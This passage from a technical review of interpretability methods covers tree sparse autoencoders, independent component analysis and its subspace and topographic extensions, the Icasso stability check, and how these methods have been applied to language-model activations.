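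The direction alone isn't enough to identify a parent either. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the concept "Monday" better than the time latent did because it is active on similar tokens, but coverage rules it out as a parent.

Absorption can go undetected even when both conditions are checked. If d* is the direction of p + c, "animal" scores 0.71 whether its child is c or the merged atom. Coverage is complete even if "animal" has a strength of only 0.01 on dogs, so the parent's strength has to be checked separately.

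Judged by both conditions, Tree SAEs contained many more valid pairs than the other designs. The test favours them somewhat, because Cao and colleagues chose the loss to satisfy the condition on the atoms. They prove that it does so for one parent and one child, on inputs that contain the child's concept. In that setting, the loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept itself, so only the parent's other inputs, which lack that concept, can keep the parent general.

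### An unknown tree and several parents

The classical results assume a known tree, and Zhao and colleagues left estimating one from data to future work. The difficulty is finding the tree while the atoms are still changing, and no theorem guarantees that moving dead latents around will find it. The amount of data is probably not the obstacle. Specifying a parent for each of 4,095 atoms takes about 49,000 bits. If the activations followed a binary tree, knowing it would save roughly 250 bits in specifying each support, so after about 200 activations the savings would equal the bits needed to describe the tree.

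A concept may also have more than one parent. "Snake" is an animal and a word that begins with "s", and language models represent spelling as well as meaning. Each product in Zhao and colleagues' regression also has two parents. A penalty can allow for multiple parents by using groups that overlap without being nested, but the one-pass algorithm then no longer applies. Mairal and colleagues describe a slower method, based on network flows, for penalties that use the largest coefficient of each group.

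The Tree SAE and the hierarchical SAE both allow a feature only one parent, so a feature that implies two broader ones can still absorb the one that isn't its parent. Suppose an activation for "snake" is the sum of three orthogonal unit directions, for "animal", "begins with s" and what is specific to snakes. Three separate atoms have an L1 norm of 3. If "animal" is the parent, the child can merge the other two directions, which lowers the norm to 2.41. The gate allows the child to fire because "animal" is fully active, but the latent for words that begin with "s" does not fire.

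A Matryoshka loss discourages this without a tree. If both parents are on the first level, that level's squared error is 1 when both are active and 2 when one is inactive. In this example, the levels are enough to discourage a parent from becoming inactive, and the explicit tree only records which latents belong together.

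## Independent subspaces and topographic ICA: features arranged by shared activity

In a tree, a child feature implies its parent. Many pairs of features are related more loosely, in that neither implies the other but both tend to be strong on the same inputs. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that features have no such relation. Two methods extend ICA to use this shared activity. Independent subspace analysis sorts features into subspaces, and topographic ICA arranges them on a map.

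### Independent sources

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) explains ICA with the example of two people talking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. The model is again x = Dz, where x holds the recordings and z the voices, called sources. The sources must be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others, but they don't have to be sparse.

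*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the dependence between the components. Principal component analysis only removes correlations, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose two independent sources each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but dependent, because exactly one of them is zero on every input.

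By Comon's uniqueness theorem, the sources are unique up to order, sign and scale if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the atoms are linearly independent. The last condition means there can be no more sources than dimensions. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance form a cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so no method could find their original directions. A single Gaussian source is allowed because mixing it with a non-Gaussian one always leaves a detectable dependence. Unlike the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries, this one doesn't limit how many sources can be active at once.

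ICA algorithms use the fact that mixtures are closer to Gaussian than their sources. One measure of the difference from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and high for a sparse source. A source that equals 1 or −1 on 1 percent of inputs, and 0 on the rest, has an excess kurtosis of 97. An equal mixture of 40 such sources has an excess kurtosis of only 2.4. A typical algorithm therefore whitens the data and then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

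### More sources than dimensions

Under superposition, a network has more features than dimensions, so Comon's theorem doesn't apply. Kagan, Linnik and Rao proved in 1973 that the atoms are still unique if all sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel. But even then, no linear transformation can recover the sources.

For example, with the three atoms used earlier, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the only linear readout that gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂ is the first coordinate of x, which also includes 0.6 times the third source. Recovering the sources requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, and a nonlinear encoder.

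Standard ICA returns at most d components from d-dimensional activations. If a 768-dimensional layer contains 4,096 features, at least 3,328 can't have a component of their own, and the components will generally respond to several features each. ICA also assumes that features are independent, but "dog" implies "animal" and a text in French is rarely also in German. ICA still finds strongly non-Gaussian directions in a language model's activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are features.

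### Components that are large together

The components that ICA finds in photographs are not independent either. For example, two components can be striped patterns with the same position, orientation and width, but with the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle. An edge of that orientation gives a large coefficient for at least one of them and often for both, with signs that depend on the edge's exact position. Over many edges, the positive and negative products of the two coefficients cancel, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. But their squares are correlated, because both coefficients are near zero wherever there is no edge.

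Two coefficients can be uncorrelated even if they are always active together. Suppose both are zero on the same 90 percent of inputs, and each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability on the rest. Their correlation is 0, but the correlation of their squares is 1. They are active together on 10 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

Whitening and rotating can't remove this dependence in general. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) proposes treating it as information about which components belong together.

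### Independent subspace analysis

Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced independent subspace analysis for images in 2000. It divides the components into groups and assumes independence only between groups. Let the data be whitened, let w₁, w₂, … be orthonormal directions, and let g run over groups of a fixed size. With a common choice of sparse distribution, the method minimises the average over all inputs of

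Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} (wᵢ·x)²)

This is the group lasso penalty, with wᵢ·x in place of the coefficients. The subspaces together have at most d dimensions and reconstruct the input exactly, so there is no trade-off between error and sparsity. The block-sparse featurizers described earlier instead allow blocks whose dimensions add up to more than d, and select a few blocks for each input.

When learned from photographs, the directions within a subspace were striped patterns with similar positions, orientations and widths, but with the stripes shifted from one pattern to the next. The length of the input's projection onto the subspace therefore indicated an edge of that orientation regardless of its exact position. Complex cells in V1 behave the same way, responding to an edge anywhere within their receptive field.

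#### Uniqueness of the subspaces

*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* states that, after whitening, the sources are unique up to the order of the subspaces and an orthogonal transformation within each. The group lasso leaves the same freedom. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves a version for complex-valued data in which no source is Gaussian.

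The theorem needs a further condition to exclude regrouping. If four one-dimensional sources are all independent, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 works as well as pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The proof rules this out by considering only transformations that map each subspace onto another completely or not at all. Later work, such as *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), instead requires irreducible subspaces, which can't be split into independent parts, and extends the result to nonlinear mixtures. Irreducibility would distinguish the circle of months from a block that combines separate features for French and legal text.

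Gaussian noise complicates this further, because it has no distinct directions for ICA to find. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller proved in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (2011) that the subspace containing the non-Gaussian signal is unique exactly when it has the smallest possible dimension.

According to *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, one can find the subspaces by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its components into groups, provided that mixtures within a subspace satisfy a condition on their entropy. This resembles training an SAE and then clustering its latents. But the theorem doesn't cover overcomplete dictionaries, for which Jerpelea and Ananthram got better results by learning the blocks during training.

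### Topographic ICA

Independent subspace analysis has sharp borders, so two components are either in the same subspace or unrelated. Topographic ICA replaces the subspaces with overlapping neighbourhoods on a grid. Let N(j) be the set of positions near position j. The objective becomes

Σⱼ √(Σ_{i in N(j)} (wᵢ·x)²)

averaged over inputs, with one term for every position. If the neighbourhoods didn't overlap, this would be independent subspace analysis again. The objective approximates the likelihood of a model in which hidden activity levels, each centred on one place on the grid, raise the variance of all the components around it.

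When topographic ICA was applied to photographs, neighbouring components developed similar orientations and positions, which changed smoothly across most of the map. According to Aalto University's *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, complex-cell behaviour appeared along with the map because each neighbourhood acts as one subspace. V1 also has complex cells, and its neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar orientations.

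The overlap removes some of the rotational freedom within a subspace. Suppose four positions are arranged in a ring and each adjacent pair forms a neighbourhood. A feature of strength 1 at a single position belongs to two neighbourhoods and adds 2 to the objective. If a rotation spreads it equally over two adjacent positions, it adds 2.41. Sparse, independent features therefore keep their own directions. A feature distributed evenly around a circle still has no preferred axes.

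On a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite sides are joined, shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole map leaves the objective unchanged, so each map has 3,200 equivalent versions. It seems that no one has proved that the data determine the map up to these symmetries. Two dimensions may also be too few. Image edges differ in horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and width, so a two-dimensional map has to separate some edges that belong together.

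### Overlapping groups on a grid

If the filter outputs wᵢ·x are replaced by the coefficients of a sparse code, the objective of topographic ICA becomes a group lasso with overlapping groups:

Ω(z) = Σⱼ ‖z_N(j)‖

The dictionary can now be overcomplete. Suppose that each neighbourhood is a square of 3 by 3 positions and that two atoms are active with strength 1. The penalty depends on the distance between them:

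| Position of the two active atoms | Lasso | Grid penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 | 14.5 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 2 | 15.7 |
| Far apart | 2 | 18 |

Training can lower the penalty by moving atoms that are often active together to nearby positions.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first learned a topographic dictionary this way in 2009, and Mairal and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011 with a different solver. They arranged 400 atoms on a 20-by-20 grid with joined edges and trained them on 100,000 whitened image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. The neighbourhoods were squares of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 positions. The solver handles the overlapping groups by giving each group its own copy of the coefficients and gradually forcing the copies to become equal.

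With both sizes, the atoms formed smooth maps of striped patterns similar to those of topographic ICA. The evidence for this is visual. Mairal and colleagues set the penalty weight so that the reconstruction error was about 40 percent of the length of a patch, because this produced visually interesting dictionaries. They did not test whether the map improves reconstruction or any other task.

### A map of unrelated features

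The penalty assumes that features share activity in a way that fits a grid. Suppose instead that all features are independent, equally common and equally strong. Every arrangement then has the same expected penalty, so the data contain no information about positions. Training would still put an atom at each of the 400 positions, but the arrangement would depend on the random initial weights and chance coincidences in the sample. Someone looking at the result could not tell that the arrangement was arbitrary.

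Features of unequal frequency produce a map with a real but misleading order. Let two neighbours in the ring of four positions occur independently with probabilities p and q, both with strength 1. The expected penalty for their neighbourhood is

p + q − 0.59pq

so placing two common features side by side saves the most. If two of the four features have a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.1, the total is 1.85 when the common ones are neighbours and 1.91 when common and rare ones alternate. The best map sorts the features by frequency, even though they occur together no more often than chance predicts. Scaling all features to the same variance, as ICA does, reduces the effect of strength but leaves this order in place. In a language model, everyday words might collect in one region and technical terms in another, which would look like an organisation by meaning.

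A shuffled control would expose both problems. One could shuffle each atom's coefficients across inputs independently, build artificial activations from the shuffled codes, and train again on those activations. The shuffle preserves how often and how strongly each feature occurs but removes any shared activity. Order in the original map is therefore evidence of shared activity only if it is absent from the map trained on shuffled data.

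Image maps already contain some evidence of this kind. The penalty depends only on the coefficients, not on how the atoms look, so it doesn't directly reward placing similar orientations side by side. Frequency alone wouldn't produce a smooth change in orientation either. Shared activity in the photographs is the most likely cause.

### Icasso, a check on repeated runs

ICA starts from random weights, and different runs can return different components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same instability among the failure modes of SAEs. In 2004, Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito developed a method called Icasso to check ICA for this instability, and used it on brain recordings.

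Icasso runs ICA many times, with new initial weights, resampled data or both. It measures the similarity of two components by the absolute correlation of their values across inputs, then groups the components by repeatedly merging the most similar clusters. The quality index of a cluster is the average similarity of its members to each other minus their average similarity to all other components. Suppose a component appears in all ten runs with a similarity of 0.95 between runs, and its similarity to everything else averages 0.05. The average within the cluster is 0.955, because it includes each member's similarity of 1 to itself, so the index is 0.955 − 0.05, or about 0.9.

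A component that appears in only one run forms a cluster of one, which also scores close to 1 by this formula. The index is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of runs that contributed to the cluster.

In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of three languages, then used Icasso to group the components into 300 clusters per language. The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. More than half of the components in each language were therefore unreliable by this standard, which a single run would not have revealed. Many of the reproducible components had clear themes, such as religion, film or mathematics, and some had counterparts in the other languages. On text embeddings, *Structure Retention in Embedding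 Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average agreement among eight runs, so stability depends on the data.

Comparisons of SAEs trained with different seeds usually give only an average or the share of latents that match. Icasso would give every latent its own score, which researchers could publish next to the latent's label. They would need a faster way to search for matches, because ten SAEs with 131,072 latents produce almost 800 billion pairs to compare, while ten runs of ICA with 300 components produce about 4 million.

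Comparing activity across inputs, as Icasso does, also avoids the problem that SAEs with similar atoms can have different codes. The spikes that ICA produces when data are scarce should fail a comparison between runs, since each run can find a different one. But errors that follow from the objective would pass. Absorption can recur in every run if it lowers the loss. A map sorted by frequency can also recur.

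### ICA on language models

Interpretability researchers had mostly used ICA as a weak baseline for SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that its weakness was partly due to the software. On a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, a standard algorithm met its convergence criterion on only 2 of 12 layers, because a few unstable components or very long activation vectors prevented convergence on the others. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 and accepted a fit once 95 percent of its components had converged, which raised the number to 10. On difficult layers, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

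The study also covered Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In all three models, random directions had nearly Gaussian values, SAE atoms were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA components were the least Gaussian. ICA maximises non-Gaussianity, so its high score is expected. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly reward non-Gaussianity.

To check whether the components have recognisable meanings, annotators examined 150 chosen at random from those that had settled. Positive and negative values of a component can have different meanings, so the annotators labelled the side with its strongest value. They were highly confident of 127 labels. A second expert wrote new sentences that should or should not activate these components, and found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One component responded strongly to gaming advice such as saving an ability for the opponents'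 attack, but not to a sentence of the same form about a dinner party.

Such labels don't show that ICA has separated the network's features. As with SAEs, running the same analysis on networks with random weights as a control would show how much of the result comes from the text alone.

ICA did about as well as public SAEs that had far more latents in two tests. In the first, classifiers that used a few ICA components detected topics and other properties about as accurately as classifiers that used SAE latents, and more accurately than those that used principal components. In the second, Liu and Han removed the components most associated with one class of text and measured whether this affected classifiers for other classes. ICA was more selective than the SAEs when a small or medium number of components were removed, but the SAEs matched or surpassed it when more were removed. Liu and Han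 caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

ICA gives an exact reconstruction only if it has as many components as there are dimensions, and nearly all of those components are then nonzero on every input. The resulting code is therefore not sparse, unlike an SAE's, and it has too few components to represent the details that a wide SAE can.

The two methods also find different directions. For most ICA components, the nearest SAE atom had only a moderate cosine similarity, with sampled examples ranging from 0.08 to 0.75. Directions with moderate similarity can still have similar activity. For example, an ICA component for the word "after" had a similarity of 0.44 to its nearest atom, but that atom's latent was the strongest one on the component's top example. In a sentence about visiting a bank, a financial component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash", while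 SAE latents tended to peak on single words.

Maximising non-Gaussianity may favour features of words and short phrases over features of a whole passage. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text a component needs before it becomes one of the 15 strongest. Less Gaussian components tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

### Independent subspaces in GPT-2

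*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) applies an idea close to independent subspace analysis to language models. It assumes that a network stores each variable, such as the previous word or the subject of the sentence, in its own subspace. The directions for one variable's values can overlap because only one value occurs at a time, but different variables occur together and so need orthogonal subspaces.

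A small test network had 12 dimensions to represent 40 features, divided into two groups of 20 with at most one active feature per group. Training placed the two groups in orthogonal subspaces without any explicit constraint requiring it.

To find such subspaces from activations alone, Huang and Hahn rotate the activation space and divide its coordinates into groups. They choose the rotation that minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. Neighbours are closer in a subspace that holds a single variable, because the activations lie along a few lines instead of spreading over a plane as they do when two variables are mixed.

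Small distances indicate low entropy. A rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the sum of the subspaces' entropies makes the subspaces less dependent on each other. This links the method to ICA. The method begins with many small subspaces and merges two of them if their mutual information stays high, so the researcher doesn't have to fix their sizes.

In the small network, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five cases in which earlier work had identified what information the model uses. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from another input and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On a scale where 0 means an even spread, the method averaged 0.71, the best alternative 0.56, and a random rotation 0.21. The best alternative did better in two of the five cases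 before corrections for the size or variance of the subspaces.

This is stronger evidence than a list of readable examples because it involves interventions on information the model is known to use. But the method divides the space into orthogonal parts whose dimensions add up to d, so it allows superposition within a variable but not between variables. This may be too strict if a model has more variables than it can keep orthogonal.

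### Latents that occur together

A topographic map of SAE latents would be informative only if the latents share activity. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then connected strongly related latents and examined the resulting clusters.

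Some pairs of latents were active together more often than they would be if they were independent, and many were active together less often. In Gemma, one cluster responded to "of" in phrases of quantity. One latent was active in every case, while others represented "some of" and "all of". The relative strength of these others changed gradually, so the latents together acted as coordinates, with "many of" closer to "some of" and "almost all of" closer to "all of".

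Another cluster, in GPT-2, contained one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that looked like a second latent for Tuesday. Viewing the eighth alongside the others showed that it indicated a day name with no space in front of it, which an interpreter who labelled latents one at a time would have missed. The principal components of the cluster's activity arranged the days in calendar order, but the links between latents did not follow that order. A map based only on which latents are active together might therefore place the seven days around the eighth latent and lose their calendar order.

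Clarke and colleagues searched for interpretable clusters by hand, so their examples don't show how common such clusters are. As the SAEs got wider, joint activity became rarer and clusters got smaller. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this is because finer latents are more independent. Wide SAEs may instead merge features that occur together into one latent, as in the earlier example of the blue square. Joint activity would then disappear from the codes even if the network's features still occurred together.

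#### Regions of the dictionary

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that occur together also have similar atoms. They used a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 latents and counted two latents as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same 256 tokens. Dividing the latents into two clusters by this measure separated code and mathematics from English prose. With three clusters, the prose split mainly into scientific papers and short messages or dialogue.

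Clusters computed from the cosine similarities of the atoms agreed with these clusters, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly permuted labels. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's cluster from its atom, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random atoms. The relation is not a coincidence, but it may be modest, because with thousands of latents even a modest relation can be that far from chance.

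The result is more about topics than about combinations of latents, because two latents can be active in the same block of 256 tokens without ever being active on the same token. They therefore need not share activity in the sense of topographic ICA. The SAE may also have created part of the similarity, since its atoms tilt relative to one another when too few latents can be active. Comparing SAEs with different sparsity levels would show whether the regions weaken as this tilt disappears.

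### Networks trained on a map

One can also train the network itself so that neighbouring units behave alike, instead of arranging features after training. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) did this in *Topoformer* with a version of the language model BERT. They placed the units of each attention layer on a grid and restricted some of the connections to nearby units. On a standard set of language tasks, the model scored 75.3, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model that also had one attention head per layer and 78.1 for one with several.

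The units formed regions with different responses to animate and inanimate subjects, or to concrete and abstract ones. The regions were weak for grammatical contrasts between closely matched sentences. The map therefore reflected broad differences in meaning better than the finer distinctions needed to explain the model's computation.

Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with an extra loss that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike (*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, 2026). They tested clusters of units by activation patching, which copies the units' values from the model's run on one input into its run on another. With the loss at full weight, clusters were 2.79 times as sufficient for producing the model's behaviour as random sets of the same size, and this advantage grew with the weight of the loss.

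Individual neurons' scores for responding to a single concept stayed the same. SAEs trained on the network used 11 percent fewer active latents, but the share of latents that never activated was 19 times as high.

Random sets are a weak comparison because topographic training puts similar units next to each other by design. An ordinary network might contain equally sufficient sets whose units are scattered across the layer. To tell whether topographic training concentrates a circuit or only moves its units together, one would have to compare the clusters with sets of units chosen from an ordinary network for their similar activity. Even if training only moves the units together, the circuit would be easier to find.

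### A topographic sparse autoencoder

No published sparse autoencoder seems to arrange its latents on a grid. The smoothness penalty of Mencattini and colleagues links neighbouring patches of an image, not neighbouring latents. Adding the grid penalty to an SAE's loss would be simple, since training needs only the penalty's gradient, not an exact solution for each code.

Two sparse, nonnegative latents that are usually active together are also positively correlated, unlike the signed components of ICA. Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes a 2013 method called correlated topographic analysis that orders components by their ordinary correlations. This method may suit SAE latents better than the original topographic ICA.

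The grid would also limit the relations the map can show. In a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, a latent has eight neighbours. That is enough to place the seven days of the week around a shared latent, but not to place dozens of species around an "animal" latent.

A fair test would compare the trained map with a map made by arranging an ordinary SAE's latents after training, and with a map made from shuffled codes. If neighbours on the trained map share more activity on new text than neighbours on either of the other maps, at the same reconstruction error and sparsity, the penalty has revealed structure that ordinary training misses. A second test would then check whether the network uses a neighbourhood as a unit, by changing all its latents together and comparing the effect with that of changing the same number of scattered latents with similar activity.
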